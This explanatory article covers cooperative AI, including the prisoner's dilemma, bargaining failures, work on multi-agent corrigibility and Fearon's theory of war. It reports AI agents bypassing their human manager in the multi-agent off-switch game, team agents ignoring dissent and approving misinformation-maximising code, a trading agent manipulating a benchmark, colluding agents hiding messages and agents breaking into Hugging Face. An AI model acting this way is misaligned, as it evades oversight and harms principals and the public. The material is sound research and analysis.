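# Cooperative AI: failures between AI systems with partly conflicting goals

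## What is a mixed-motive problem between AI systems?

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people with different goals can reach outcomes that are good for all of them, and why they often fail to. Much of the work concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Today these are usually language models with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent acts for a person or an organisation, called its principal. When agents with different principals interact, the principals' interests usually agree in some ways and conflict in others. Researchers call such a situation mixed-motive.

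Suppose two software developers, Ana and Ben, work for different firms, and each has a coding agent that runs tests on the same rented server. An agent can submit its jobs one at a time or all at once. If both submit one at a time, both finish in good time. If only one submits everything at once, it finishes even sooner and the other's jobs time out. If both submit everything at once, the server slows down so much that both finish late. Ana and Ben agree that an overloaded server is bad, but they disagree about whose jobs should go first.

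### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this case with a table of payoffs. A payoff measures numerically how good an outcome is for one party. The payoffs here are Ana's and Ben's, and each agent picks the action that gives its own principal the highest payoff. An agent cooperates by submitting jobs one at a time and defects by submitting them all at once.

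| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana's agent cooperates** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 3 |
| **Ana's agent defects** | Ana 3, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma. Ana's agent must choose before it knows what Ben's agent does. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ana earns 2 if her agent cooperates and 3 if it defects. If Ben's agent defects, she earns 0 if her agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. Defecting earns her more in both cases. A choice that does best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. The table is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for Ben's agent too. Both agents therefore defect, and Ana and Ben earn 1 each, as shown in the bottom right cell.

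That cell is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party can gain by changing only its own. If Ana's agent alone switched to cooperating, Ana would drop from 1 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium. From mutual cooperation, either agent can raise its principal's payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and an agent that cooperates alone can raise its principal's payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. But an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Moving from 1 each to 2 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 1 each to 3 for Ana and 0 for Ben would not be one, since Ben loses. The principals get 1 each instead of the 2 each they could have had, even though both agents do just what their principals want.

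The same game fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability that Ana's agent cooperates and *q* the probability that Ben's does. Weight the four cells by their probabilities, add them up, and Ana's expected payoff comes to

1 + 2*q* − *p*

while Ben's is 1 + 2*p* − *q*. Cooperation by Ana's agent costs Ana 1 and gives Ben 2. Her agent controls only *p*, so the part of the formula that it can change always tells against cooperating, however likely Ben's agent is to cooperate.

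A social dilemma is a mixed-motive situation in which each party gains by not cooperating (defecting), yet all do better if all cooperate. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London, gives climate change as an example: each nation's own emissions matter little, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. When many users share a resource and together deplete or spoil it, the result is the tragedy of the commons. A thousand coding agents sharing one server would be in that position. The argument for defecting applies only to a single encounter. When the same two agents meet repeatedly, each can retaliate against defection by defecting later, and Baumann points out that the prospect of retaliation can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

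Baumann also uses the term social dilemma more widely, for games in which only one of two reasons to defect is present. Greed, in this usage, is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in the standard game. Fear is the loss avoided by defecting against a defector, 1 − 0 = 1. The words label differences between payoffs and imply nothing about feelings. Changing a single number in the standard game removes one of the two:

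| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Reason to defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fear |
| Chicken | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | greed |

In the Stag Hunt, an agent that is confident the other will cooperate has no reason to defect, because cooperating is the best reply to cooperation. Good information may therefore be enough for the two to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with the same confidence still has a reason to defect, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3, more than cooperating would. In Chicken, a server crashes if both agents defect by flooding it. Each agent would rather give way than crash the server, but would prefer that the other gave way. If one agent can convince the other that it will defect no matter what, it gets 3 for its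 principal. If both try this, both principals get −1.

### Coordination, rivalry and bargaining

Mixed-motive games lie between two extremes. One is the pure coordination game, where the players' interests agree completely. Suppose Ana's and Ben's scheduling agents each have to choose one of two video services for a call, and neither Ana nor Ben cares which. Each person gets 2 if the agents choose the same service and 0 if they don't. The game has two equally good equilibria, and the agents fail only if they pick different services. Drivers face the same problem in choosing which side of the road to use, and a convention solves it.

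The zero-sum game is at the other end, where one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose two buying agents compete for the last ticket to a concert at a fixed price. Only one principal can get it, and no outcome is better than another for both, so they can't gain by cooperating. Few real contests are purely zero-sum. If each agent can pay a fee to jump the queue, the contest becomes a mixed-motive game, because both principals are better off if neither agent pays than if both do.

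In a bargaining game, the parties gain from a deal but want different deals. Suppose Ana's agent is selling a used laptop for which Ana would take $60 or more, and Ben's agent is buying for Ben, who would pay up to $100. The agents name a price at the same moment, and the sale goes through only if the prices match. If both say $80, neither gains by changing its price alone, since any other price would prevent the sale. The same holds for every price between $60 and $100. Failure can also be an equilibrium. If Ana's agent asks $110 and Ben's offers $50, neither can make the sale happen by changing its price alone without a loss to its own principal. All of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the concept does not determine which one the agents will reach. Theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Ana's agent may hold out for $90 and Ben's for $70 because they have different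 views of what is fair, and then a sale worth $40 to Ana and Ben together falls through.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents can see which outcome would be better for both, but neither has an incentive to bring it about. Bargaining is difficult for a different reason. Many outcomes would be better for both agents than no deal, but they disagree over which one to choose.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

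In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures between AI systems by what goals the agents have and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, such as two scheduling agents that log in to different video services. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, where cooperation is wanted. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since it covers military clashes and extortion but also Ana's and Ben's agents clogging a server without any hostility.

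Collusion is the reverse case, where cooperation is unwanted. Suppose two shops let agents set their prices. For the shops, keeping prices high together is the cooperative outcome, worth 2 each, and undercutting is defection. The customers, who are not in the table, do best when both shops defect. A Pareto improvement for the parties in a game can therefore harm people outside it, so "more cooperation" is not a safe goal until someone has specified who should cooperate with whom. Hammond and colleagues list markets and steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking text) as settings for collusion.

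Hammond and colleagues then name seven risk factors for these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know things that others do not), network effects (a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of a whole group), selection pressures (training and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops), problems with commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has), and multi-agent security (groups of agents open new routes for attack). These factors are largely independent of the agents' incentives. For example, private information can stop two agents with the same goal from coordinating, or lead a buyer and a seller to misjudge what price the other would accept. The list is not meant to be complete, and its items overlap.

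The taxonomy has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes. They note that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so their number is a sign of wide interest more than of agreement. They also conceded in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare, and that those in use were often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses.

### How the field took shape

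Research on groups of interacting programs goes back to the 1970s. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed uniting the parts that bear on cooperation under one name. The team, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They defined Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes tools for cooperation among people, such as translation software or better voting procedures, as well as the conduct of AI agents. They also warned that much research would deal only with pure common interest, and wanted more work on mixed motives, which give rise to problems of trust, deception and commitment.

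Dafoe and colleagues organised the subject around four capabilities and illustrated each with self-driving cars. Understanding means grasping what other agents believe, want and can do, such as whether a pedestrian with a phone has noticed the car. Communication lets a car warn the drivers behind it of debris on the road. Commitment matters when one car wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic and another will make room only if the first binds itself to move along and not stay in the gap. Institutions are the rules and norms that govern these interactions, such as a congestion charge.

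In the example of Ana and Ben's server, understanding alone does not help, because an agent that predicts the other's choice perfectly still earns more by defecting. Talk alone does not help either if the agents can break promises without penalty. Commitment helps if both agents can bind themselves to cooperate on condition that the other does, because they then choose between 2 points each and 1 point each. An institution also works. If the server's operator deducts 2 points for flooding, a lone defector earns 1 instead of 3, mutual defection earns −1 each, and cooperating becomes the dominant strategy. Any deduction above 1 point is enough, because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 in the formula above.

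A second line of work began in the same year at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* by Jesse Clifton (2020), set out technical and political ways to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to alter the course of civilisation. The agenda drew on game theory, machine learning, international relations and behavioural economics. In the preface, the Center said it studies conflict because threats made by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. This is a judgement about what could happen, since no such case between AI systems had been observed, but the Center cited the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats between states have been.

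The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to the foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*. *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the sum as an endowment and gives the donor's earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The foundation pays for research, workshops and fellowships, and it published Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy as its first technical report.

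### From small learners to language models

In the field's early years, an "agent" in an experiment was usually a small program trained by reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received rewards, and shifted towards the actions that earned more. In Baumann's experiments, which are typical, two learners played the prisoner's dilemma for 4,000 episodes, each starting with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. Without intervention, they learned to defect because, as the formula for Ana's payoff shows, each could raise its own reward only by lowering its own probability of cooperating. With the payoffs of the server game, each learner's expected payoff would fall from 1.25 to 1. Baumann then added a planning agent that handed out extra rewards and punishments, and the learners came to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after he switched the planner off, but in others cooperation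 needed continued incentives.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants reflect the change of subject. In 2023 the foundation supported a contest built on Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios for reinforcement learners. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, whose trained agents had to cope with unfamiliar partners. A $450,000 grant that began the same year funded a study of negotiation, deception and cooperation in large language models. A 2024 grant of $293,574 funded work on how norms arise among AI agents, with test environments that include GovSim, a simulation in which language models manage a common resource.

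A small learner has learned only from the game it is playing, and its reward in that game determines the strategy it settles on. A language model starts the game with tendencies formed by human text and later training, and it can talk to the other player. Ana's formula still describes what each choice is worth to her, but it no longer predicts what her agent will do, so that has to be tested by experiment.

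In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British government's research agency ARIA announced a fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million in four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight. Its premise is that most groups of agents still work for a single principal, but mixed populations with many principals are beginning to appear. Google DeepMind, which builds such agents, predicts in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another.

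The full terms of Schmidt Sciences' call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, exclude "toy systems". Simple auctions and repeated matrix games like the ones above qualify only with a credible method for carrying the results over to language-using agents with tools and lasting memory. This restricts the use of such games as evidence about deployed agents, not as a vocabulary for describing problems. The call also excludes solutions that require one party to control all the agents, which would not help Ana, who has no authority over Ben's agent. The subject has narrowed since 2020, as the call also rules out tools that help people cooperate with one another, and work with no clear safety purpose that makes agents better at cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues had counted both as central goals.

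Applications closed in early August 2026, and the funders expected to name the recipients in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog, whose latest post is from 9 September 2026, lists no awards from the fund.

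## Why would AI systems that each serve their user well still fail together?

Most work on AI safety concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its user or developer wants. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. The argument has four premises:

1. Many AI systems will act for different principals.
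2. The interests of those principals partly conflict.
3. A loyal agent takes its own principal's side. It picks whatever serves that principal best, given what it expects the other agents to do.
4. When every agent does this, they can end in an equilibrium that is worse for every principal than another outcome they could have reached.

If the premises hold, making each agent loyal does not guarantee a good outcome for anyone. Few people would deny that principals' interests partly conflict, and taking the principal's side is close to what "loyal" means. The third premise, that many agents will act for different principals, is a forecast, and Hammond and colleagues give economic reasons for it. An agent that acts and adapts on its own has an advantage over one that needs a person, and a company can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies.

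The server game from the last section shows that loyal agents can end in a bad equilibrium. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents know exactly what their principals want, have no goals of their own, never deceive their principals and stop when told to. Both agents still flood the server, and Ana and Ben still get 1 each instead of 2. Better alignment can't help, because both agents are already fully aligned with their principals. Ana and Ben would gain if a bug made both agents submit jobs one at a time, against their principals' interests. But if only Ana's agent had the bug, Ana would get 0, so she has good reason to fix it.

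This shows that such failures are possible, but how common they are depends on how many real situations resemble a prisoner's dilemma and on whether the principals or their agents can change the game.

### Corrigible agents in a group

The argument is one case of a wider claim that safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that every member has. Researchers have studied this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

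*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) provides the standard model. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. It does not know how much the action is worth to the human. Suppose it thinks that 10 and −6 are equally likely. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the agent waits, a human who knows the true value allows the action if it is worth 10 and switches the agent off if it is worth −6. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 5, so the agent leaves the off switch alone because it is unsure what the human wants.

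Waiting is worth less if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, measure the human's tendency to err with a number β. The human allows an action of value *u* with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), which gets closer to a coin toss as β grows. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

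|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent is therefore less willing to wait if it is sure of its estimate or its overseer is unreliable. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then put two such agents under one marketing manager. Each agent can launch an advertising campaign, scrap it, or wait for the manager's decision. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Both aim to increase the firm's profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 and earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what each campaign would earn alone. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign. The table gives the profit each agent expects under its own beliefs, with agent 1 first. It omits scrapping, which is never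 the best choice here.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without asking, although both expect a higher profit if both wait. By launching its own campaign, an agent prevents the manager from choosing to run only the other one, which the agent expects would lose money.

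The threshold for a single agent also explains the group's failure. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's decision depends on the difference its own campaign makes, which is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). Agent 1 believes this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. It would wait only if the mean were below half the variance, or 0.16, so it launches. If each agent's estimate is *m* for its own campaign and −*m* for the other's, the same calculation makes joint launching an equilibrium for any *m* above 0.3, so the example does not depend on 0.48 being so close to 0.5.

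If the two profits add up, agent 1 adds *u*₁ whatever agent 2 does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of corrigible agents is then itself corrigible, whatever its size. But a small departure from this additivity is enough to break the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. An agent with an estimate of 0.4 would wait if it were alone, but if the other launches, its estimate rises to 0.55 and it launches too. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining profits, though they leave the supporting plots to a longer version of the paper.

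These are theorems about idealised agents with fixed beliefs, and they cover only one overseer. Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several principals to future work and expect it to be harder. In an earlier version of the paper, they illustrate that case with two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. In their invented payoffs, each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching what the other does, so this is a Stag Hunt in which mutual suspicion leads to the worse equilibrium, where both act.

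Groups of agents can be corrigible. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found particular cases in which designers can make agents defer to a human by giving them suitable uncertainty about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. Designers have to examine the group, however, because both advertising agents would have passed if each had been tested alone.

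### Teams of language models

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single AI agent with a team of agents running on the same language model and given the same tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consultancy proposal, and each of these drew on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company. In one, the client is a regional bank that wants to grow and raise its margins. Countrywide Financial had pursued that aim through discriminatory lending, which cost it a $335 million settlement. In the team condition, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns e-mailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal.

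In the other two tasks, coding agents built software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded each proposal for business value and for ethics. "Ethics" here means following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and for the two programs it means recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written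 each proposal judged 74 of them and also rated single agents higher on ethics, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two causes. When a manager agent divided the work, an agent that prepared only the financial projections tended not to consider whom the plan might hurt. When an agent did object, the others ignored its e-mails and then stopped writing to it. Reviewers did not help much. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved the plan, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues also varied the size, roles and connections of 90 consultancies and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these.

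The size of the gap depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, while GPT-5-mini often failed to send e-mails in the right format. All the models date from 2025, so the size of the gap in current models is an open question. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model keeps to its principles when working alone but departs from them in a team.

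The agents in each team also shared one goal and one principal. The experiment is therefore evidence that a group can lack a property its members have, but not that loyal agents with different principals will fail. Agents with a common goal raise other problems, as when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

### An old human problem

The main objection to the four premises is that a loyal assistant would be good at solving social dilemmas. People have long faced such dilemmas over shared pastures and fisheries, and have partly solved them with contracts, laws and reputations. Ana's agent would notice that flooding the server leaves both principals 1 point worse off, write to Ben's agent and draft an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. The prisoner's dilemma excludes this only by assumption, because the table gives each agent two moves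 and doesn't let either propose a deal. On this view, if researchers solve alignment, people will have excellent help with coordination, and a separate field of cooperative AI is unnecessary.

AI researcher Andrew Critch and alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this question in 2021. Critch had already written about risks from many interacting systems with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020). In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

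In the longest of these, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, because companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than boards and regulators can follow, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The ending is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Critch calls the competitive pressure to produce a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that keeps running whichever agents carry out its steps. He argues that aligning or shutting down a single company or system may not stop it, so people arguably also need to reduce the pressure.

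Christiano replied in the comments that the story seemed to describe ordinary misalignment. An aligned company would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, he argued, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help. Christiano also thought that preserving human values would reduce a company's efficiency so little that competition would not drive those values out. War and insecure property seemed to him more obvious routes to harm, and for those cases he wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people could delegate the design of cooperative AI to AI systems that were aligned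 but not yet cooperative.

Critch answered that he meant to describe a bargaining failure. In his scenario, each board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even if the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all of them to slow down, but a board that does so alone falls behind, and antitrust law may prevent an agreement. Critch also expected companies that ignored human values to gain a larger early advantage than Christiano expected.

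Christiano was right about Critch's original story, in which the companies have opaque objectives that grew out of training for productive business. Critch accepted in the discussion that one could call this misalignment. Even in his revised story, the chief executive is highly but not perfectly aligned. But the revised story is closer to the four premises, because the loss of control starts with an instruction that each board has good competitive reasons to give. Christiano and Critch still disagree about whether the companies would reach a bargain in time. Critch thought the companies were on course to fail without new research. He added that one more researcher would do more good by working on agreements between rivals, because technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want.

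### What AI changes

The problem is old, so the case for a separate field depends on what AI adds. The clearest addition is speed. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. A slower war would leave more time for someone to propose peace. In a variant, people receive the false alarm and retaliate themselves, with the same result, so automation is not the only cause. In both versions, the war also results from each country trying to prevent an attack by threatening a worse one.

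The same story contains a new means of commitment, a machine that is certain to retaliate. Such a machine makes a threat believable, but it also makes a mistake hard to undo. Software can make promises believable too. If Ben's agent could inspect the code of Ana's agent and verify that it will cooperate whenever Ben's does, their deal over the server would no longer depend on trust.

AI also changes how many parties there are and how alike they are. A firm can run thousands of copies of an agent, which it could not do with its best human negotiator. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that similar agents can all fail at once on the same unusual input. A person watching them may mistake the failure for agreement, since every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence.

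Similarity might also help. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are exact copies in identical positions, so whatever one does, the other does too. Then *p* = *q*, and Ana's expected payoff of 1 + 2*q* − *p* becomes 1 + *p*, which is highest when both cooperate. Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should reason this way, because its choice does not cause its copy's choice.

Some of these changes could make cooperation easier, since agents that communicate easily and can read each other's code could reach deals that people could not. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem would go away if agents simply became more capable. The speed and number of agents still weaken the comparison with human history, because courts, boards and diplomats work at a human pace and deal with a limited number of parties. The old solutions may still work, but someone has to rebuild them for agents.

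### Agents that serve everyone

Another objection is that a truly aligned AI would care about everyone's interests, not just its user's, and so would not defect. An agent that maximises the sum of the two payoffs would indeed always cooperate. Ana's payoff of 1 + 2*q* − *p* and Ben's of 1 + 2*p* − *q* add up to 2 + *p* + *q*, so each agent's cooperation raises the total by 1. An agent that favours its own principal will also cooperate if it gives the other's payoff more than half as much weight, because cooperating lowers its own principal's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

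But Ana and Ben choose their agents, and Ana does better with a loyal agent whichever kind Ben uses. She gets 1 rather than 0 if his agent is loyal, and 3 rather than 2 if it is impartial. Choosing an agent is therefore the same prisoner's dilemma as before, now played by the principals. The objection holds only if principals care about one another, or if someone other than the user decides how much weight an agent gives to outsiders.

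That someone could be a government or a developer. A developer whose model serves both Ana and Ben can train it to respect the interests of third parties, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude already go beyond doing whatever the user wants. The objection therefore has some force while a few companies supply most agents, but less if customers can run their own model or switch to a rival whose agents drive harder bargains.

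Impartial agents would also have to agree on what serves everyone. In the laptop sale, Ana and Ben's combined gain is the same at every price both would accept, so maximising it does not determine a price, and the sale can still fall through. A common goal is not always enough either. The two advertising agents had the firm's profit as their only goal, and they bypassed their manager because they disagreed about which campaign would be more profitable.

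## How can agents end in conflict when a better deal exists?

Agents that can talk may be able to escape a social dilemma by proposing a deal, but people and states can talk too, and they still go to court and to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides. However a war divides the disputed territory, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal they both preferred, not only that each expected to gain from fighting. Fearon noted that legal scholars had studied the same puzzle in lawsuits that go to trial. It also arises wherever AI agents can harm each other at some loss to themselves, for example through a price war or a cyberattack.

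### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole prize, and each loses 20 whatever the result. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30, so A's share could be anything between 30 and 70.

To see that this doesn't depend on even odds, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*_A and *c*_B be the costs of fighting. A expects *p* − *c*_A from a fight and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*_B. Both prefer a deal that gives A the share *x* whenever

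*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_B

The width of this bargaining range is *c*_A + *c*_B, the total the two save by not fighting. If A's odds of winning improve, the range shifts in A's favour but does not close. If A wins 80 per cent of the time, A's share has to lie between 60 and 100.

The result needs three assumptions, which Fearon considered mild for states. First, there is a true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes to gamble, so each values half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of the whole. Third, the prize is divisible. A badly designed agent could violate the second assumption. If a developer rewards an agent only for winning more than 70, an even split earns it nothing, so it does better by fighting for the whole prize.

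### Private information

Now suppose B may be stronger than it looks. With probability *q* it is strong and wins 80 per cent of fights, so it expects 60 from fighting. Otherwise it is weak and wins half. Only B knows which it is. A makes one offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least what B expects from a fight.

| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
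| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |
| 30 | B accepts, A keeps 70 | they fight, A expects 0 | 70(1 − *q*) |

A's payoff from fighting a strong B is 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. A's expected payoff is therefore 70(1 − *q*) from the low offer and 40 from the high one, so the low offer is better for A when *q* is below 3/7. A fight then breaks out with probability *q*, the chance that B is strong. If *q* is 0.3, A makes the low offer because it expects 49 from it. Thirty per cent of such disputes then end in a fight, which lowers the two sides' combined payoff by 40. A has made no error in these cases, although it would have kept 40 by making the high offer.

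In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, *q* determines how often such disputes end in a fight, but A cannot know in advance which ones will.

A can't find out how strong B is by asking. A weak B gets 60 instead of 30 if it passes for strong, so it has good reason to claim strength too. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

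A signal carries information only if a weak side would not want to send it. Mobilising an army can meet that condition, but it can also bring on the war it was meant to prevent. A side with true and useful information may still be unable to share it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but Russia would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about its chances, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

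Hammond and colleagues point out that these failures come from incentives, so more capable AI would not remove them by default. They also describe a trading simulation in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.

AI could weaken this cause of conflict if agents could prove what they claim. Suppose B can prove its strength without revealing anything else. A can then offer 65 to a B that supplies the proof and 30 to one that does not. A strong B gets 65 instead of 60, a weak B gets the same 30 as before, and A keeps 35 instead of getting nothing from a fight. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be better able than states to prove their claims, because they consist of machine-readable code and because cryptography and tools for examining a model's internal workings could help to check a claim. They add that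 many results on transparency between agents are still theoretical.

### Deals that one side would break

Two sides with no secrets from each other can still fail to settle if neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and one form of it comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side loses 20 by fighting, and a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Attacking first is then worth 60, so a peaceful split is safe only if each side gets at least 60, which is impossible with a prize of 100. Both sides would prefer an even split to a fight that both start at once, which is worth 30 to each, but a side that trusts the other to keep the split is open to a surprise attack.

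No safe deal exists when the difference between A's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second is larger than *c*_A + *c*_B. Here the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the costs add up to 0.4. Repeated dealings, which can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, don't help if the first strike eliminates the victim. Fearon doubted that wars often start for this reason alone. He thought that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of safe deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. For instance, if whoever strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time, only splits that give each side between 45 and 55 per cent are safe.

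Shifts in power create a commitment problem even without any advantage in attacking first. Suppose the prize is worth 100 this year and 100 next year, a fight this year settles both, and B loses 20 by fighting in either year. B wins 80 per cent of fights this year, but A will win 80 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to B. If B waits, fighting next year will be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so A will be able to demand everything. Even if A gives up all of this year's prize, B ends up with only 100 by waiting, so B attacks now.

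Both would be better off if B received 75 in each year. B would get 150 in total, and A would get 50 instead of the 20 it expects from a fight this year. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to leave B its 75. Neither side has misjudged the other. B attacks because it expects bad peace terms later, even if it does not fear invasion.

AI capabilities can change quickly, and a side that expects its rival to deploy a better system next year is in B's position now. Surprise could also be an advantage in cyberattacks. Both points are conjectures, with no recorded case between AI agents to support them. Hammond and colleagues add that people can deploy agents from a distance and create or delete them easily, so other parties have little reason to trust the agents.

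Fearon thought that two states in a pure Stag Hunt, where each would attack only if it expected the other to attack, could easily avoid conflict by talking. But automated systems that respond within seconds may leave no time for that.

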